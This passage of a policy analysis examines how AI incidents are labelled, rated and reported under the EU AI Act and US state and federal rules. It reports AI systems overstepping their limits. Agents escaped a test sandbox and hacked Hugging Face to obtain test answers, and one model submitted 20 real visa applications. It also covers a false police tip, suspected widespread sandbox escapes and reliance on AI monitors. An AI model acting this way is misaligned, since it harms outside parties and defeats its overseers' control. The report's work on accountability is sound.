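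Small differences between groups remain doubtful even after careful correction. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared two conditions of a language-model experiment, with 300 labels for each. After correction, the interval for the difference ran from about −15 to +20 percentage points, so the effect could be large in either direction. Changing 21 of the 600 labels would have removed the uncorrected difference. Many year-to-year changes on an incident dashboard involve fewer than 21 incidents.

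When a severity category is rare, a label alone also can't establish how severe a single incident was. In the example, slightly more than half of the "severe" labels are wrong, so anyone who wants to act on one should read the incident reports first.

### Uneven reporting

Even if every label were correct, a dashboard would count only the incidents that reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues list six stages an incident must pass to get there. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The chances of passing each stage multiply, so if one kind of harm has an 80% chance at every stage and another has a 60% chance, about 26% of the first kind and 5% of the second would end up in the database. If the two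 kinds were equally common, the first would appear more than five times as common as the second.

A study of chatbots and self-harm shows how far incident counts can differ from the actual number of cases. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They also estimated how many such conversations took place in the United States, using figures from OpenAI and estimates of chatbot use.

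| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds and the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. These estimates are rough because they assume that OpenAI's figures hold for other companies' chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues give a probability of only 59% to their conclusion that use grew while the risk per conversation fell. Still, relabelling the 14 database entries could not have shown whether chatbot use was growing faster than the harm.

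Some counting problems come from labels. In the OECD's monitor, the same search produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, which left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The OECD acknowledges that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to create a separate entry. Better matching of articles could merge those duplicates, but it couldn't add cases that no journalist covered.

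The press leaves out some harm to workers. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found 600 entries in the OECD's monitor that listed US workers among those affected, and warned that relying on news probably overrepresents industries such as entertainment. The Hollywood strikes, for instance, received heavy coverage regardless of how much AI affected workers elsewhere. The AI Incident Database had no label for incidents involving workers, so Ledford searched for keywords, read the results and identified 57. A new label would make such incidents easier to find, but a chart of them by industry would still partly reflect which industries journalists covered. MIT notes that its severity scale rates individual incidents and so misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

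The OECD tries to adjust for growing press interest by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI news events. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that incidents are increasing in number but stable as a share of AI events, while according to the monitor's page the share has fallen. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) likewise compares 14 themes by their share of coverage. Shares track what the press writes about better than raw counts do, but they are a poor measure of safety, because the share of incidents would halve if journalists wrote twice as much about AI but reported the same number of harms.

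## Legal duties and compliance claims that depend on a label

Under the EU AI Act, a company that decides an incident was "serious" must tell the authorities within 15 days, and sometimes within two, but it may not have to tell anyone if it decides the incident was not serious.

### Serious incidents in the EU

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition. A serious incident is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

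- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Before the Act took effect, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also pointed out that it was unclear how different people would assess "serious" in the same way.

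The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026.

| Type of serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other | 15 days after becoming aware |

These are outer limits, and in most cases the provider (the company that supplies the system) must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. It can send an incomplete report first and must then investigate.

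For medical devices, and for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, the article requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. A hospital patient's death could therefore be missing from a count of AI Act reports even if everyone followed the rules.

### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendment

Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so a company has to label the system before it labels the incident. One group of these systems covers listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, though Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system in those areas qualifies. The other group covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules.

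Providers largely decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, a provider can determine that a system in a listed area is not high-risk because its task is narrow or administrative. The provider must still register the system, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, so outsiders can at least see that it used the exemption. For products, the classification can depend on whether the AI has a safety function. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bases this on the purpose "as determined by the provider" and excludes functions such as convenience and performance optimisation.

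The same amendment postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponed sections include the rules that define "high-risk" but not Article 73, so a provider could argue that it has nothing to report under Article 73 until the relevant date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with that reading, because it doesn't list the rules for high-risk systems among those that authorities began enforcing in August 2026.

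The rules don't apply to systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, so someone also has to decide whether to label a change "significant". Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030.

The Commission had to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* gives 7 November as the end of the consultation. Before the amendment moved the high-risk dates, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

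### A recruitment error under the EU definition

Suppose a tool copies each applicant's work history from a CV into a standard form, and recruiters at one company then filter the forms by years of experience. For four months the tool skips any job held before a career break, so it understates the experience of 600 applicants, mostly women. Of these, 90 miss an interview they would otherwise have had. Assume the high-risk rules already apply.

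| Judgement | Reading that leads to a report | Reading that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool high-risk? | Recruitment is a listed use | The tool only reformats text, which is a narrow task |
| Did it lead to the rejections? | Recruiters relied on its figures | Recruiters chose the filter and could have opened the CVs |
| Did anyone infringe a duty that protects fundamental rights? | The error put women at a disadvantage | It affected anyone with a career break, and experience is a fair criterion |
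| Was the infringement serious enough? | 90 people lost a chance of a job | One employer and 90 people are not "large-scale" |

The last judgement comes from the draft guidance, which counts an infringement of rights only if it is significant and large-scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025). The Act's definition has no such condition, and read literally it would cover an infringement affecting a single applicant. The draft therefore greatly reduces the number of incidents companies must report, but it leaves them to decide what counts as large-scale.

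Suppose 70% of qualified reviewers would choose the first reading on each row, and their four answers were independent. Only 24% would conclude that the provider must report (0.7^4), and two random reviewers would reach opposite conclusions 36% of the time. In practice, a cautious reviewer would probably lean the same way on every row, which would raise the 24%. But the example shows that most reviewers can conclude there is no duty to report even when a majority thinks each condition is met. The first row alone is difficult to judge, given that the two MIT reviewers had a weighted kappa of only 0.56 on EU risk levels.

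The 15-day deadline depends on a fifth judgement, about when the provider became "aware". If an applicant complains on 2 March and the provider's engineers confirm the pattern on 20 March, the deadline is 17 March if the complaint made the provider aware, or 4 April if only the confirmation did. A report sent on 30 March is on time only under the second reading.

### One breach under two sets of laws

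Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty doesn't depend on the high-risk label, and the 2026 amendment did not postpone it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of agents built on two of its models. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that EU law required OpenAI to report it, but that the law may not cover similar incidents in future.

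The answer is less clear in the United States. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and all three define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies that definition to the Hugging Face breach.

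Three of its four categories don't fit because they require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An incident must meet all three conditions of the fourth category to qualify.

| Condition | Arnold and Llerena's assessment |
|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Possible, but the agents may simply have used every available means, and it is unclear whether they hid anything |
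| This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | Arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks, not an attack on a real company |
| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet, with no injuries and limited financial loss |

They conclude that the breach arguably did not have to be reported in any of the three states. This result differs from the EU one mostly because the legal definitions differ, so the difference doesn't show that raters are unreliable. Reliability matters within the fourth category, where two competent lawyers with the same facts could disagree about what counts as deception by a machine.

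Arnold and Llerena's best objection is that the law makes a report conditional on conclusions that depend on the information the report is meant to supply. Nobody can tell whether an agent was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about catastrophic risk, without details that only the developer has. Even a mandatory report needs to include little more than a date and a short summary.

### The federal process of October 2026

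The US government began to build its own reporting system in October 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day three agencies published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.

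The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent breaks its operator's limits in a "significant" way without anyone telling it to. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. An event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident is a near miss. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and don't classify the event as primarily a control incident.

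This definition easily covers the Hugging Face breach. A case that Anthropic disclosed in October is harder to classify. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form, but the copy failed to load. The model instead found the real form on a government website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident, and the model did cross a boundary. But the government processed none of the applications, so a rater inside the company could argue that the actions weren't "significant". Someone else could answer that filing anything on a live government site is significant, even if it is never processed.

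The practices also call for "severity scoring" of incidents and near misses, and some of the other practices may apply only above a certain severity. But the agencies don't provide a scale, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until they provide one, two companies could follow the same practice and score the same event differently.

### Cut-offs in CVSS scores

Software security rules have relied on severity scores for much longer. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* lists US executive orders and the payment card industry's security rules among those that depend on data from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A rule based on severity scores can fail a system or set a repair deadline when a flaw's score reaches a given threshold.

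The survey by Wunder and colleagues can be used to estimate how often such a decision would depend on the analyst. For the cross-site scripting flaw in Open edX, answers from 42 of 97 analysts produced a score of at least 7.0, and answers from six produced a score below 4.0.

| If the rule fails any flaw scored | Analysts who would fail it | Two analysts would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 or more | 94% | 12% of the time |
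| 7.0 or more | 43% | 50% of the time |

The analysts and their answers are the same in both rows. A cut-off of 7.0 falls where opinion on this flaw is most divided, but for another flaw that point might be 4.0. Anyone setting a cut-off could first check where raters' scores cluster and avoid placing it in the middle of a cluster.

Compliance can also depend on which source supplies the severity score. The NVD and Wordfence rate User Interaction differently for CVE-2023-7063, which puts the flaw in different severity bands. A company could meet a repair deadline according to one source and miss it according to the other, so a rule needs to name its source. Naming the NVD used to be enough, but NIST, which runs the NVD, no longer routinely scores flaws that already have a score. The only available score will often come from the organisation that issued the CVE, which may be the company that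 wrote the software.

### Companies that rate their own failures

Under most of these rules, the company decides what the system is for, whether the harm was serious, whether the AI caused it and when the company knew. It can save money or avoid embarrassment depending on how it answers each of these questions.

Companies that fail to report a serious incident under the EU AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins. The fine encourages reporting only if somebody else might find out about the incident. Hoefer describes a reason not to report, which is that a candid report records what failed and what the engineers knew. That information helps prevent the next incident, but it is equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. To reduce this fear, the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission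 of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company's lawyers a little, although the facts in the report remain just as damaging.

Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed embarrassing incidents, so self-interest doesn't always lead to silence. But outsiders can't compare these disclosures with the incidents that companies labelled as minor and kept to themselves.

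Poor monitoring can also benefit a company, even unintentionally, by delaying the start of a reporting deadline. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. If the deadline ran from discovery, as it does in the EU, the first two months would not count. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. The president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch for these escapes. If a company that does this reported no incidents, it would mean only that its monitoring software had flagged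 none.

The best available figures on self-rating come from software, where vendors' published scores are on average only about 0.3 points below the NVD's. But CVSS scores are public, and other organisations can challenge them. An internal decision that an AI incident was not serious is usually neither public nor open to challenge, so self-rating may understate severity more for AI incidents than it does for software.

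### Arguments for and against thresholds

Critics of thresholds object that a company can collect opinions and pick the label it wants. In the Open edX example, a company that needed a score below 7.0 could ask three analysts and keep the lowest answer. About 92% of the time, at least one of the three would score the flaw below 7.0, even if all of them gave honest opinions. Thresholds can also discourage people from looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, companies gain by doing it badly or not at all.

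The case for thresholds is that authorities have to act on some incidents and not others. If there were thousands of escapes in one summer, fully investigating each one would take time away from the few that mattered. Companies also need to know in advance what they must report, and inspectors need a rule clear enough to show that a company broke it. A rule to "report anything concerning" would leave even more to the company's judgement than a rule to "report any death within ten days".

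Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of threshold. As with severity scales, raters have little to argue about when someone has died, except whether the AI was responsible, but they can argue indefinitely about what counts as "significant" or "materially increased". How much a wrong label matters also depends on what the label triggers. Arnold and Llerena suggest wide categories for short, easy reports and narrow ones for demanding disclosures. A company would then lose little by reporting a borderline case, which should reduce the temptation to relabel it. Article 73 partly does this by accepting incomplete first reports and a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link, but neither provision helps until the provider has classified the incident as serious.

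### Evidence for a claim of no severe incidents

Suppose a company records 5,000 failures in a year, labels none of them severe, and announces that it had "no severe incidents this year". The claim depends on 5,000 separate labelling decisions, and a reader would need more information to judge it.

A second rater should label a sample of the failures without seeing the first labels. If this rater checks 300 at random and finds none severe, as many as about 50 of the 5,000 (1%) could still be severe. If exactly one was severe, a random sample would have to include 4,750 of the 5,000 to have a 95% chance of containing it. A better plan is for the second rater to label every failure first rated one level below "severe", where a mistake is most likely, and a random sample of the rest.

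The company should also publish an agreement coefficient and its interval. But if neither rater calls any incident severe, kappa is undefined, and two careful raters would show the same 100% agreement as two who never use the label. The raters therefore need to be tested on severe cases. The company could mix in 50 incidents from elsewhere that an outside panel had judged severe. If the raters recognised 45 of them, their detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. The coefficient from this mixed set would need the reweighting described earlier before it applied to the company's own records.

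Readers also need the labels the raters assigned before any discussion. "Both raters found no severe incidents" is a much stronger statement than "one rater found four, and after a meeting they agreed on none". The change may be proper, for example if the rater had misread a report, but the reasons for it should be available.

The last item is a record of every label change, with the date, the reason and the approver's name. Labels should change as facts emerge, and first reports are often wrong. But if upward and downward changes were equally likely, the chance of eight in a row all being downward would be 1 in 256. A run like that, especially just before a reporting deadline, would justify an outside review.

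With this evidence, the company could claim, more narrowly but more credibly, that two raters independently checked all the borderline failures and 300 others, found none of them severe, and recognised 45 of 50 known severe cases. Even this claim would cover only the failures that the company noticed.

### What current rules require

Article 73, the state definition of a critical safety incident and the federal practice on severity scoring do not require a second rater, an agreement coefficient or the original labels. The federal practice calls for clear criteria, which should help, but a company can write clear criteria without testing whether two people apply them the same way.

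Some of the rules come close to providing for a check on how reliably people label incidents. The federal agencies encourage companies to work with independent external auditors, and Hoefer notes that the practices call for tamper-resistant logs and after-action reports. An auditor could use these to relabel a sample of incidents. However, the practices are voluntary, and evidence of what an agent did doesn't show how people labelled it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to NIST's incident response guidelines as future work, and that update would be a natural place to add a reliability check.

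In the EU, the 2026 amendment lets the AI Office appoint outside auditors for the systems it supervises and order companies to keep any data needed to assess compliance. The Office could use such an order to preserve original labels and records of changes, but it would have to issue the order before a company overwrote them.
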